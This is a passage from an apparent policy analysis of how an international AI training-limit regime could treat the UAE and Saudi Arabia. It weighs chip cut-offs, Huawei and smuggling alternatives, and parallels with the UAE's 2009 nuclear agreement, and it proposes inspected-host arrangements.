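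A cut-off is much better at preventing growth. A cut-off at the end of 2026 would stop the remaining 800 MW of Stargate UAE, 88 per cent of the cluster's planned compute, and the other 4 GW of the campus. It would achieve even more in Saudi Arabia, where the November 2025 licence allows Humain at most about 89,000 H100-equivalents. If many of those chips had not yet arrived, the country would stay below the 80,000 it would need to break the looser cap within a year.

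A threat to cut off chip supplies has to come before the chips arrive. Saudi Arabia could have about 170,000 H100-equivalents by the autumn of 2027, and the UAE could have more than 2 million early in 2028. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the threat is already too late for either country, since even Humain's small cloud can reach that total in 24 days.

Supplier states would also lose much of their influence if they carried out the threat. A government that expects more deliveries has a reason to respect the limits and American ownership of the chips. Once deliveries have stopped for good, it has less to lose by seizing the hardware on its soil.

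### Chips from China

A buyer who could no longer get American chips would probably turn to Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's output will equal 23 million H100s, so Huawei's will be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the top of Epoch's range. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by Chris McGuire, concludes that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia.

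Huawei's output is small compared with Nvidia's, but it would still be large enough to threaten a regime. It is three and a half times the size of the first phase of Stargate UAE, and a state that obtained a tenth of it could exceed the looser cap within a year. A cut-off state would only need to find a seller willing to supply some tens of thousands of H100-equivalents, and would not have to match American companies.

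Huawei may have few AI chips to spare. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, based on existing orders. Demand comes from Chinese firms that want a domestic alternative to Nvidia. An order from Abu Dhabi would have to displace some of their orders. The Chinese government might accept that to gain a new ally in the Gulf, but probably not on a large scale.

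Many of the chips are also poorly suited to training. According to Epoch AI, half of the 1.5 million use slower memory and are meant for reading the user's prompt, the first stage of answering. Another 430,000 are an older model, built with foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. Only about 320,000 are the 950DT, the new version with faster memory, and each is about half as fast as an H100. Replacing the first phase of Stargate UAE would take about 506,000 950DTs, more than Huawei will make this year.

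Abu Dhabi could afford the 506,000 Huawei chips, as well as the larger buildings and extra electricity they would need. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the Huawei chips would cost about $10 billion, compared with about $4 billion for 100,000 of Nvidia's.

The supply of high-bandwidth memory will limit Huawei's chip production for some time. Epoch AI expects the company to use up its stockpile of foreign-made memory in 2026. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

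Switching to Chinese chips would also take time. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. The Chinese company DeepSeek had to delay training a model because it used Huawei hardware, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Engineers in Abu Dhabi have less experience with these chips than DeepSeek, so they would probably need longer.

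Both Gulf states would have some experience with Huawei to build on, since G42 once used its equipment and Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023. But a Gulf government that went back to Huawei would risk violating American export rules as well as losing its supply of AI chips. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate those rules, because Huawei probably made them with American technology.

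American officials are also more reluctant to cut anyone off because the buyer could return to Huawei. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) argues for the sales partly on the grounds that clear American standards give emerging markets a reason to choose American technology over Chinese. A cut-off would take that reason away, and other buyers would notice.

### Renting and smuggling

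Renting chips abroad would be easier than rebuilding on Chinese ones. The American rule on remote access covers customers with a parent company in China or another embargoed country, so an Emirati company can legally rent chips almost anywhere. If the United States stopped exports to the UAE without changing that rule, G42 could move its larger training runs abroad.

The US government could close most of this market. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Washington could order them to turn Emirati customers away. The other 29 per cent came to nearly 6 million H100-equivalents. American companies own part of that too, and a good deal of it is in China, but a state that was cut off would need little of it for a small training run. Eighty H100s running for a year are enough for 10^24 FLOP, and a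 small cloud company in almost any country could supply them. A run of 10^27 FLOP would need a thousand times as many, and few companies outside the United States and China could provide that many without anyone noticing.

Emirati companies also have their own operations abroad. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East*, Core42 was already running AI chips in several parts of the world in May 2025, and Khazna was planning a 100 MW site in Turkey. An embargo that applied only to Emirati territory would not cover these operations. BIS could extend it to any company headquartered in the UAE, as it does for Chinese companies.

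A regime might even prefer a cut-off state to rent from member states, where inspectors could watch the chips.

China's experience gives some idea of how many chips smuggling could supply. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is 2.6 times the compute of Stargate UAE's first phase and about a third of China's total compute at the time. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* also reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

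The UAE is a much smaller market than China, with fewer companies through which to place and hide orders. But its ports and trading firms handle goods from around the world, and its buyers could pay a high premium. A tenth of what reached China would be 66,000 H100-equivalents, enough to replace the chips that fail over three years at the first phase of Stargate UAE.

### What the United States would lose

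A cut-off would also hurt the United States, and Gulf governments have spent years increasing the potential damage by investing in American technology companies. MGX has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers. Powers (2026), in *Nvidia in the Gulf*, argues that Gulf stakes in Silicon Valley helped support an American economy that increasingly depends on rising asset prices. He also argues that the Gulf got little technology in return, and that this is one reason its governments now want data centres at home.

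The US government can freeze Emirati shareholdings, so the UAE's existing investments give it a reason to avoid a quarrel. But the UAE also has leverage, because it can withhold future investment. Most of the $1.4 trillion it has pledged to invest in the United States is still to come, as is most of the matching investment in American data centres. A president who had announced those sums as a personal success would find it awkward to lose them.

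The American AI industry could probably manage without Gulf investment. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt that investment and slow data-centre construction, but would probably not derail it. Losing the money would hurt some companies more than others, especially OpenAI, which has been talking to Gulf funds about its next financing round and plans to use the Abu Dhabi cluster.

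Some American companies may also come to need the sites. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* reports that Silicon Valley is exploring whether to move some of its computing abroad, and that both Gulf states want the business. Others would rather keep that computing in democracies. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition* that democracies have only a narrow window to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. An administration that shared their view would give up less by refusing Gulf chip orders.

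Military help has brought the UAE more than money alone had. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*, Sheikh Tahnoon and other officials had lobbied for chips for years, and they went directly to the White House after the war with Iran began. They pointed to India, which had gained trade benefits after becoming a major defence partner in 2016, and the July 2026 rule followed.

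That rule put the UAE in a new export group. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, notes that every other country in the group belongs to the multilateral export control regimes, in which governments coordinate what they sell. Israel and Saudi Arabia are not in the group. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that being a great partner against Iran does not prove a country can keep a data centre secure.

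His objection also applies to a cut-off. If the UAE can earn chips by helping in a war, it may expect the same help to protect it when it breaks a rule about AI. Few US officials will want to stop a chip shipment over a prohibited training run when the United States needs Emirati bases.

### MGX and the stablecoin

In one sentence of the July rule, BIS promises to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX. The promise caused an argument because of how MGX had paid for an unrelated investment. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, reports that MGX invested $2 billion in Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, using the stablecoin USD1. World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with President Trump's family, issues USD1.

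A stablecoin is a digital token meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. The issuer receives a dollar for each token, holds the money in safe assets such as government bonds, and normally keeps the interest. At an interest rate of 4 per cent, $2 billion in tokens would earn the issuer $80 million a year for as long as they stayed in circulation. MGX's choice of USD1 was therefore worth a lot to the token's issuer, a new company, even though the $2 billion itself went to Binance.

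Senator Elizabeth Warren called the rule "corrupt". She said the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 per cent of World Liberty, and that Trump had made $263 million from the deal. She wanted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, to explain the rule to Congress. Another Democrat, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, said it looked like a possible "illegal pay-to-play scheme".

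The White House denied any conflict of interest, according to The Jerusalem Post. The Commerce Department cited the military partnership and the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion as its reasons. CNBC found no evidence in the rule that the crypto deals had influenced it.

An official notice would be unlikely to mention any influence from World Liberty, so the omission proves little. But the critics have not shown that there was a bargain. The war and the May 2025 chip deal could be enough to explain the rule. Freifeld reports that the department called the new access consistent with the May 2025 framework, which suggests that at least part of the access was already planned.

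A threat to withhold chips works only if Emirati leaders believe it. If they think their business with the US president's family will protect them, they may ignore the threat even if he means it. Other members of a restriction regime might also suspect that Washington would overlook Emirati violations, and be slower to accept limits themselves.

### Nvidia after Jensen Huang

Jensen Huang, one of the most effective advocates of sales to the Gulf, left the leadership of Nvidia in November 2026 after a personal scandal that, Hancock reports, involved a suspected Chinese spy. Mohammed Soliman told her that the relationship with Nvidia was by now "solid and institutional", but that it might lose momentum without Huang as its main driver.

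Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, expected Nvidia to become more cautious. Huang had been the public face of the company's campaign to sell AI systems to governments, and he knew Gulf leaders personally. Winter-Levy assumed Nvidia would honour its contracts, pay more attention to compliance and end-use checks, and announce fewer large deals.

If he is right, Nvidia might resist a cut-off less than it would have under Huang. It could also bear the loss. The 100,000 chips for the first phase of Stargate UAE are 1.7 per cent of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell in 2026. Because demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, Nvidia could probably sell the Gulf's chips to someone else within weeks. It would still have reason to worry that other governments might hesitate to rely on hardware that Washington could withhold from them too.

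The scandal also gave Congress a new reason to act. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, urged it to pass several chip-control bills, and John Moolenaar wanted export controls in the annual defence bill. But Congress has little direct power over individual sales, as someone Hancock interviewed pointed out, because the executive branch grants the licences.

### Whether the threat is credible

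The threat is most credible against Humain. Humain needs a licence for each large order, so American officials could stop its growth by not acting on its applications, and few American companies depend on its data centres yet. Saudi Arabia has promised almost $1 trillion of investment in the United States, which makes a long embargo unlikely, but officials could easily delay licences for a few months and deny that the delay was deliberate.

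G42 would be harder to pressure. Its licence-free access ends on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts, so officials could again apply pressure by letting the access expire. But OpenAI and Oracle could then buy the remaining chips for Stargate UAE themselves. If G42 became an American company, as Emirati officials have reportedly said it plans to, BIS would find it even harder to single it out.

To stop the growth of compute in the UAE altogether, the United States would have to apply the cutoff to its own companies. That would mean telling OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft to abandon projects it had encouraged, and offending a government that had just helped it in a war. The United States seems unlikely to do this over a single suspicious training run, and more likely to do it after clear proof that the UAE had seized a cluster or passed thousands of chips to China.

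The end of licensing for approved buyers further weakens the threat. Licences for G42 used to cause arguments inside the administration, and each new order gave opponents a chance to object. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that there would no longer be room for that debate. Anyone who wants to stop a shipment now has to persuade the government to change a rule, a bigger and more public step than delaying an application.

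The supplier states could make a cut-off more credible by agreeing in advance which violations would trigger it. Officials in Washington would then have less room to bargain over each case, and Abu Dhabi could not expect to settle the matter with one president. But the United States would have to sign the agreement and keep to it, because it controls the chip designs and has the strongest reasons to make an exception for the UAE.

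## Choosing between full membership, inspected host status and exclusion

The threat of a chip cut-off weakens as Gulf data centres acquire more chips, so a regime designer who wants lasting limits has to decide what else to ask of the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Between full membership and exclusion, a host state could accept training limits and inspectors without getting a vote, or it could sign nothing while the foreign companies on its soil obeyed their own governments.

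| Arrangement | What the host agrees to | Who enforces it | Main cost | Likely way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full membership | All limits, inspections anywhere in the country, controls on research | Inspectors and the host's own police and courts | More governments have to agree on each change | The host blocks a change, or leaves and keeps its chips |
| Inspected host | Training limits and access for inspectors | Inspectors, backed by control of chip deliveries | Suppliers have to promise chips or services in return | The host shuts inspectors out once it has enough chips |
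| Operators' obligations alone | Nothing | The operators' home governments | Little, beyond a law at home | The host or a local company takes over the chips |
| Exclusion with chip denial | Nothing | Supplier states' customs and intelligence agencies | Lost sales, investment and military help | Chips already in the country keep running |

### What each arrangement would involve

As a full member, the UAE would have to apply the limits to its own ministries and universities as well as to OpenAI, and it might not get much power in return. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, it would start without a seat on the Executive Council, though the council could later admit states with "specific leverage over AI development". The drafters want changes to need approval from only a few governments, so that the rules can keep up with the technology. They hope to attract other countries with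 security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Without a council seat, full membership would not be very different from inspected host status.

An inspected host would sign a narrower treaty. It would promise that nobody on its territory would exceed the training limit, and that inspectors could enter the country, reach the machines and install their instruments. The treaty might also require the host to cut power to a cluster when inspectors found a forbidden training run. The treaty would not necessarily restrict research, so MBZUAI might still be able to publish ways to train models with less compute.

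Relying on operators would be quickest, because the United States could order OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft to respect the limit wherever they work, without any action by the UAE. That would cover most of Stargate UAE for as long as the American operators stayed, but it would miss chips that G42 or the Emirati government ran for itself. China would also be hard to persuade, because it would have to accept American reports about American companies at a site that Chinese inspectors had no right to enter.

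Excluding a country requires no negotiation with it, but the members would be treating a partner as a suspect. They would have to monitor its AI clusters from outside and decide how to respond if they saw something alarming.

These arrangements can overlap. Any regime that included the United States would bind American operators in the Gulf, regardless of what the host country signed. So the practical question is what a regime should add to those obligations.

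### Does a host need a vote?

A host can give inspectors the legal consent they need in a treaty, without having a vote. The need for consent is a common argument for full membership, but it supports inspected host status equally well.

A better argument for a vote is that governments are more likely to keep rules they helped to make. If they can get a bad rule changed, they have less reason to leave the regime over it. Saudi Arabia's conduct in the Iran war gives this some support. It refused to let the United States use its bases after the United States had gone to war with little consultation. Both Gulf governments have reason to doubt that a regime run by the United States and China would protect their interests.

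The history of nuclear arms control suggests the opposite. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other parties. Of about 190 parties, only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. For most of the others, the benefits of membership or the pressure to stay evidently outweighed the unequal terms.

Those states still have some say. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects their nuclear sites, gives every member state a vote in its general conference, and both the UAE and Saudi Arabia have been members for decades. An AI regime could similarly let host states vote on the inspectorate's budget, its procedures and complaints about inspectors, while leaving the training limits to a smaller council.

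That would avoid much of the problem with vetoes. Suppose every council member could block a change, and each had an independent 90 per cent chance of supporting a necessary one. Two members would both agree 81 per cent of the time, four members 66 per cent, and the five supplier states 59 per cent. Adding the two Gulf states would reduce that to 48 per cent. Real governments influence each other, so the true figures would differ, but each extra veto makes a change less likely. Delay matters because algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a cap that takes two years to lower will be nine times too loose by then.

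Majority voting would solve the veto problem too, but the United States and China would probably not let other countries outvote them on how powerful their AI systems could be.

Giving seats to states with many chips would also reward them for building. Qatar, India or Turkey might conclude that they needed a large cluster to get a seat, and rush to finish one before the negotiations ended. The NPT dealt with this problem by using a cut-off date. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so India gained no legal status from its later tests. An AI regime could likewise count only chips installed before a date that has already passed. But states denied a seat this way may stay outside the regime, as India, Israel and Pakistan have stayed outside the NPT.

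### The UAE's nuclear bargain of 2009

The UAE has already agreed to something close to inspected host status for its nuclear programme. In 2008, when it wanted reactors but had no nuclear power stations or fuel plants, it said it would buy fuel abroad instead of enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 and can produce either reactor fuel or bomb material. Reprocessing extracts plutonium, the other main bomb material, from used reactor fuel.

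The United States and the UAE signed a first version of their agreement in January 2009, then reopened it, mainly to add an explicit ban on both activities. They signed the revised text, printed in U.S. Congress' *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009), on 21 May. It came into force that December, so a voluntary policy had become a binding obligation in a little over a year and a half.

The agreement required IAEA inspections of all nuclear activities in the UAE or under its control anywhere. Before Washington would license any exports, the UAE also had to bring into force the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 111-331*, senators were told that no earlier bilateral American agreement had imposed this condition. The sequence is a useful model for AI because inspection rights were in place before the UAE received the equipment.

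In return, the United States promised to try to ensure a reliable supply of fuel. It also promised not to withhold its consent to gain a commercial advantage. The UAE has since built four reactors, which supply about a quarter of its electricity, so it got what it wanted from the bargain.

Several of the clauses could be adapted for chips:

| Clause in the 2009 agreement | Possible equivalent for AI | How well it would transfer |
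|---|---|---|
| No enrichment or reprocessing in the UAE | No training runs above the limit | Poorly, because permitted and forbidden work use the same chips |
| Wider inspection rights before any exports | Inspection rights before further chip deliveries | Well for future chips, too late for those already delivered |
| American inspection rights if the IAEA stops its checks | Inspection by another government if the AI inspectorate fails | Well, if both sides agree on the government |
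| The UAE may not unreasonably reject American inspectors | The same rule for inspectors from any council member | Well on paper; Chinese inspectors would test it |
| Nuclear material limited to what the reactors need | Chips limited to what declared customers need | Fairly well, though customer demand is hard to predict |
| Return of equipment after a serious violation, at fair market value | Return of chips on the same terms | Better than for reactors |
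| Key duties continue while the material stays in the country | Limits continue while the chips stay in the country | Well |

A right of return is more practical for chips than for a reactor, because workers can load racks onto an aircraft. For the first phase of Stargate UAE, the United States would owe at most about $4 billion for the chips, and less as they aged. The host could still block their removal, but it would be breaking a treaty if it had agreed to such a clause. Under the American rule of July 2026, by contrast, G42 can keep the chips even if its approval lapses.

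The continuing duties are equally valuable. A state could otherwise collect its chips, cancel the treaty and carry on training.

### Saudi Arabia's different deal

Saudi Arabia resisted the same nuclear terms for more than a decade, refusing to give up enrichment or adopt the Additional Protocol. In 2023 its energy minister said the kingdom planned to develop the "entire nuclear fuel cycle". The Trump administration eventually dropped both demands. The two countries' energy ministers signed a nuclear cooperation agreement and a separate agreement on inspections in July 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

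An analysis by the Arms Control Association (2026), an American group that opposes the deal, sets out the deal's terms. The two governments will spend two years studying whether to enrich uranium in Saudi Arabia. If they agree to go ahead with American technology, the plant could enrich to 5 per cent at first, and to 20 per cent after a further study. The IAEA may inspect sites where the two countries cooperate, at 24 hours' notice or less. It apparently gets no new right to visit other places where it suspects hidden work. Providing that access is a main purpose of the Additional Protocol.

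Congress can still object, but it has little time. On 15 October, two Democratic senators introduced a resolution to block the agreement, according to the Office of Senator Jeff Merkley's *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). If Trump vetoed such a resolution, its supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), published on 3 December, predicts that the agreement will enter into force later that month. The Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, so the next Congress may make the agreement harder to carry out. Trump has also insisted that Saudi Arabia first join the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, though the agreement contains no such condition.

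Saudi Arabia's bargaining position in the nuclear talks rested partly on other suppliers. It had long said that it could turn to China or Russia, according to Khaleej Times' *US says it reaches nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia*. The Arms Control Association doubts that either would have sold it enrichment technology, since neither had done so before and Russia prefers to sell fuel along with its reactors. But the United States conceded without testing whether they would. In AI, the alternative supplier is weaker for now, because Huawei makes so few chips. If Washington made the same mistake in AI talks, it would give up more leverage than it had in the nuclear talks.

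The Saudi deal may also undo part of the Emirati one. The 2009 agreement entitles the UAE to terms no less favourable than those of any other state in the Middle East without nuclear weapons. If Saudi Arabia gets better terms, the UAE can ask Washington to discuss an amendment. The UAE would not automatically gain the right to enrich uranium, but it would have a good argument for it. The UAE would probably make the same complaint if an AI regime offered Saudi Arabia easier inspections, even if the AI treaty had no equal-terms clause.

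The weaker Saudi model would matter more for AI under a lower compute cap. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, a dangerous cluster would need about 80,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw about 63 megawatts if its ratio of compute to power matched that of Stargate UAE's first phase. Inspectors could probably find such a site even without a right to search the whole country. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a dangerous cluster would need only 80 H100-equivalents, drawing about 63 kilowatts, and inspections confined to listed sites would miss it.

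### Where chips differ from reactors

Reactors cannot enrich uranium, so the UAE could give up enrichment and reprocessing plants and still run its nuclear power stations. An inspector who found either kind of plant would have found a violation. Data centres can't be divided this way, because the chips that run a hospital's AI model can also train a forbidden one. The host would have to agree not to use its chips for forbidden training, and inspectors would need to know what the chips were being used for.

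Reactors need fresh fuel every year or two, so a supplier can keep applying pressure for decades. Chips run for years without another delivery, so an AI treaty would have to rely more on inspectors inside the country.

A strict limit on AI training would require the UAE to give up more than it did in its 2009 nuclear agreement. That agreement covered enrichment and reprocessing plants, which the UAE had never built, whereas its researchers have already exceeded 10^24 FLOP in training runs. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would be closer to the nuclear agreement, since no Gulf developer is known to have attempted a run of that size.

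The IAEA was also ready to carry out inspections, with decades of experience and an existing agreement with the UAE. An AI regime would have to create an agency, train its inspectors and probably develop some of their instruments while more chips arrived.

The closest nuclear parallel to Stargate UAE is the proposed Saudi enrichment plant. According to press reports cited by the Arms Control Association, Americans might build and run it as a "black box", with Saudi staff given no access to the centrifuges. The association warns that Saudi Arabia could try to seize the plant if relations broke down, and that knowledge might leak even without a seizure. A regime that relied on OpenAI and Oracle to control a cluster in Abu Dhabi would run both risks.

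### Pax Silica

The UAE already belongs to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply of minerals, energy, chips and data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Japan and South Korea, signed its declaration in December 2025, and that membership had grown to 25 by August 2026. The Netherlands, Germany, Greece and the European Commission joined in June, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). The group therefore includes at least four of the five supplier states. Taiwan attended the first summit as a guest.

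Qatar was the first Gulf state to sign up to the US-led Pax Silica initiative, on 12 January 2026 (The New Arab's *What is Pax Silica and why Qatar, UAE joined the US-led alliance* (2026)). The UAE followed two days later at a ceremony in Abu Dhabi (The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026)). Saudi Arabia had not joined by then. Jacob Helberg, who designed the initiative, had held first talks in Riyadh but did not say whether he would invite the kingdom to join, and noted that it already had a large AI deal with Washington (Gulf News' *Major move*). Saudi Arabia does not appear to have joined since, although three of the 25 signatories joined between late June and August and may not all be widely known.

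Pax Silica does not limit AI development. Its declaration is not binding (Ng, 2025, *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain*). It aims to give trusted partners access to American technology, and in March 2026 it had no licensing requirements (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

If anything, the Pax Silica group leans against limits on AI. At its June summit, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI, which MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Bahrain, Qatar and the UAE signed it, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*.

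The supplier states could still use the meetings to discuss what they would do if a host broke the rules, since most of them already attend. To commit themselves to anything, they would need a different agreement and a change in policy by the United States, which is promoting the statement against strict regulation.

### A coalition of democracies

In *The Compute Coalition*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in June 2026, Phillips-Robins, Winter-Levy and Teddy Tawil propose a coalition of democracies that would pool their land, electricity, capital and control of supply chains. Members could speed up approval of each other's data-centre investments, do joint research on AI safety and agree on standards for reporting incidents. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are monarchies, so they would presumably not qualify as full members. The paper treats Gulf states as competitors in attracting AI developers.

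The paper's financial model compares a 100 MW data centre in ten countries, including the UAE but not Saudi Arabia, and finds that speed matters most. A one-year delay costs an American site about $543 million over its life, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. A data centre in the UAE takes about 22 months to go from approval to running chips, compared with 24 in the United States, and the two countries rank highest of the ten. If the Iran war slowed Emirati projects by a year and a half, the UAE would drop to fourth. These results depend on many contestable assumptions and on limited public data.

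The coalition would not cap training, and its stated aim is to shift the lead towards democracies without speeding up AI construction overall. It could still reduce the Gulf problem. If Finland or Canada could connect a data centre as quickly as Abu Dhabi, American companies would have less reason to put their next cluster in the Gulf. A regime would then have fewer chips to worry about there, without anyone having to refuse a sale.

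This would not affect the chips already in Abu Dhabi, and a faster building programme in democracies might unintentionally increase the world's total. It could also make a treaty harder to reach, because a government that had just seen Washington steer investment elsewhere on political grounds might be reluctant to admit US inspectors.

### What the Gulf governments want

The UAE and Saudi Arabia, like the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit, held in Britain in November 2023. The declaration recognised that advanced AI had the potential to cause catastrophic harm, but it did not commit the signatories to any limits on AI.

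Since then, the UAE has mostly talked about access and growth. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* describes a commitment to "a trusted and inclusive global AI ecosystem", driven by innovation and secure supply chains. In an article after the same summit, the UAE Embassy in Washington praised the 35 signatories for recommitting to "pro-innovation policy". The UAE presents itself as a reliable partner that wants to help shape the rules. That fits with accepting security checks, but it does not imply that the UAE would accept a cap on what its own laboratories may train.

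Saudi Arabia has been more protective of its freedom to act than the UAE, at least in nuclear matters, but in AI it has shown some flexibility about jurisdiction. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law, under which foreign governments and companies could run data centres in the kingdom subject to another country's laws. The aim was to attract customers who worry about where their data is stored. A government willing to let foreign law apply inside a data centre for commercial reasons might also admit foreign inspectors if doing so secured enough customers or chips.

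Neither government appears to have stated a position on a binding cap on AI training. Nobody has made them a serious offer, so their public statements are a weak guide to what they would accept. The UAE gave up uranium enrichment when it was offered reactors, and G42 dropped Huawei when it was offered American chips. Saudi Arabia waited for better nuclear terms and got them.

### A procedure for choosing

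A designer could work through five questions for each host state:

1. Could the chips in the country, including those on order, complete a forbidden run before other governments could respond? If not, the regime can leave the state out and keep watching deliveries.
2. How many chips could the host use if foreign operators left? If they would be too few to break the limit, the operators' own obligations are enough.
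3. Can suppliers still keep the host below the danger level by withholding chips? If they can, they should make further deliveries depend on inspection rights. If they can't, they will have to offer something else, such as security guarantees or access to AI services.
4. Does the limit depend on finding very small clusters or restricting research? Both need the host's police, courts and universities, so the regime should seek full membership.
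5. Would the host's vote let it block changes to the limit? If so, the regime should offer it a vote on how inspections work instead.

The choice among these options depends on whether China takes part in the regime. Under a US-China agreement, a host that refused its terms would have no major chip supplier. If the supplier states acted without China, China could keep training its own models and might sell chips to a host that had fallen out with Washington.

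| Host and training cap | US-China agreement | Supplier states only |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, 10^27 FLOP | Inspected host, with American and Chinese inspectors | Inspected host, in return for continued chip access |
| Saudi Arabia, 10^27 FLOP | Inspected host, before Humain's next large delivery | Inspection terms in export licences, then a treaty as its own compute grows |
| Either state, 10^24 FLOP | Full membership without a veto | Unlikely to hold |

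China would be a bigger problem than the Gulf for a supplier-only regime with a limit of 10^24 FLOP. It had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly eight times the first phase of Stargate UAE, and the United States would be unlikely to hold its own companies to such a low limit while Chinese companies exceeded it. If the United States and China agreed on a cap that low, nearly every country would need to join, and the UAE and Saudi Arabia would be ordinary cases.

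### Applying it to the UAE

The first phase of Stargate UAE alone could exceed the looser cap in about four months, so a regime cannot leave the UAE out. Obligations on operators would not be enough, because G42 could probably keep many of the chips if OpenAI left and eventually learn to use them. Withholding chips can still prevent the rest of the gigawatt cluster from being built, but it will not undo the first phase once it is complete.

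Under a US-China agreement, the UAE should therefore be an inspected host. The 2009 agreement provides much of the text, including the rule against unreasonably rejecting inspectors. The main difficulty would be access for Chinese inspectors, because OpenAI and the American government would worry about secrets and the nearby air base. They might more easily accept inspectors chosen jointly by both powers, or from a third country both trust. The UAE could have a vote in the inspectorate and a promise that members would keep selling it chips for permitted work.

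If the supplier states acted alone, they would be less able to offer a worldwide halt, and Emirati officials could reasonably ask why they should limit themselves while China did not. But the inspectors could come from the United States, which already has an export control officer in Dubai. The deadline of 6 April 2027 for G42's licence-free access gives Washington a natural moment to ask for inspections. BIS could renew the approval on condition that the UAE accepted them, along with a training limit, at every large cluster, including government-run ones. If the deadline passes without conditions, Washington may have to wait until the UAE wants something else.

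Full membership would add little in the case of either the UAE or Saudi Arabia under the looser cap. The strongest reason to offer it would arise if the UAE refused to sign without it. A seat without a veto would then be a reasonable concession.

### Applying it to Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia is at an earlier stage. Even if Humain carries out its plans for August 2027, its own cloud will be somewhat too small to break the looser cap within a year, but it would be large enough if Humain took over even a fifth of the chips meant for its American customer.

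The regime should settle inspection terms before most of those chips arrive in the summer of 2027. Under a US-China agreement, Saudi Arabia would not have the alternative suppliers that helped it in the nuclear talks, so members could insist on access to any large cluster, including unlisted ones. They should also ask for better export controls. The American government's assessment of the nuclear deal, quoted by the Arms Control Association, found that the kingdom "currently lacks comprehensive export control and dual-use regulations". Without such laws, Saudi officials might be unable to stop a local company from reselling chips even if they wanted to.

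If China stayed outside the regime, the United States could start with Humain's export licences. BIS could make delivery conditional on inspections and a training limit, without waiting for a treaty. Those conditions would cover Humain's American chips but not hardware that Saudi Arabia bought from Huawei. Saudi Arabia also knows from the nuclear talks that mentioning another supplier can improve an American offer. Washington would have more leverage if it asked for a treaty while Humain was still waiting for its chips.
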